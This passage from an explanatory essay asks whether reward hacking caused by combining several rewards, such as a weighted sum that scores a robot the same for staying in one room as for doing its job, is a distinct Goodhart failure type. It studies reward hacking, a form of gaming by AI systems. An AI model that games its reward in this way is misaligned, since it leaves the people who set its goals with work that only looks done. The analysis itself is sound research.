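Li and colleagues make the most direct published claim that aggregation is special. They describe multi-reward hacking as reward hacking with "a distinctive origin", because it can occur even when every reward is legitimate. They also call it a property of the combined reward, not of any individual reward.

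But their formal definition makes it a special case of ordinary reward hacking, in which the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. The parts score meets that definition because it ranks 200 shades above 67 lamps. The definition applies whether the cause is a bad measurement or a bad formula.

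These positions are compatible. A composite can be one more scalar proxy, as its critics say, and still fail for a reason that a single measurement could not. The adversarial type already classifies failures by their source. It is defined by who breaks the link between proxy and goal, while the other three types describe how the link breaks. An aggregation type could also classify failures by source and overlap with the extremal type, as the workshop does.

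Li and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also leaves out ties. With equal weights, the robot that had to visit two rooms earned the same reward whether it did its job or never left the first room. This would not count as reward hacking under their definition, because the bad policy doesn't score higher than the good one, but the weighted sum has still failed to distinguish them.

Nobody appears to have formally proposed aggregation as a fifth type of Goodhart failure. Anyone who did would need to distinguish it from failures of measurement. One possible test is to keep the components and the available options fixed and ask whether a different formula would have selected a better option. In the workshop example, using the minimum of the two counts would have done so. If a school cuts art because its score covers only reading and arithmetic, no formula using those two results could reflect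 whether the pupils had learned any art.
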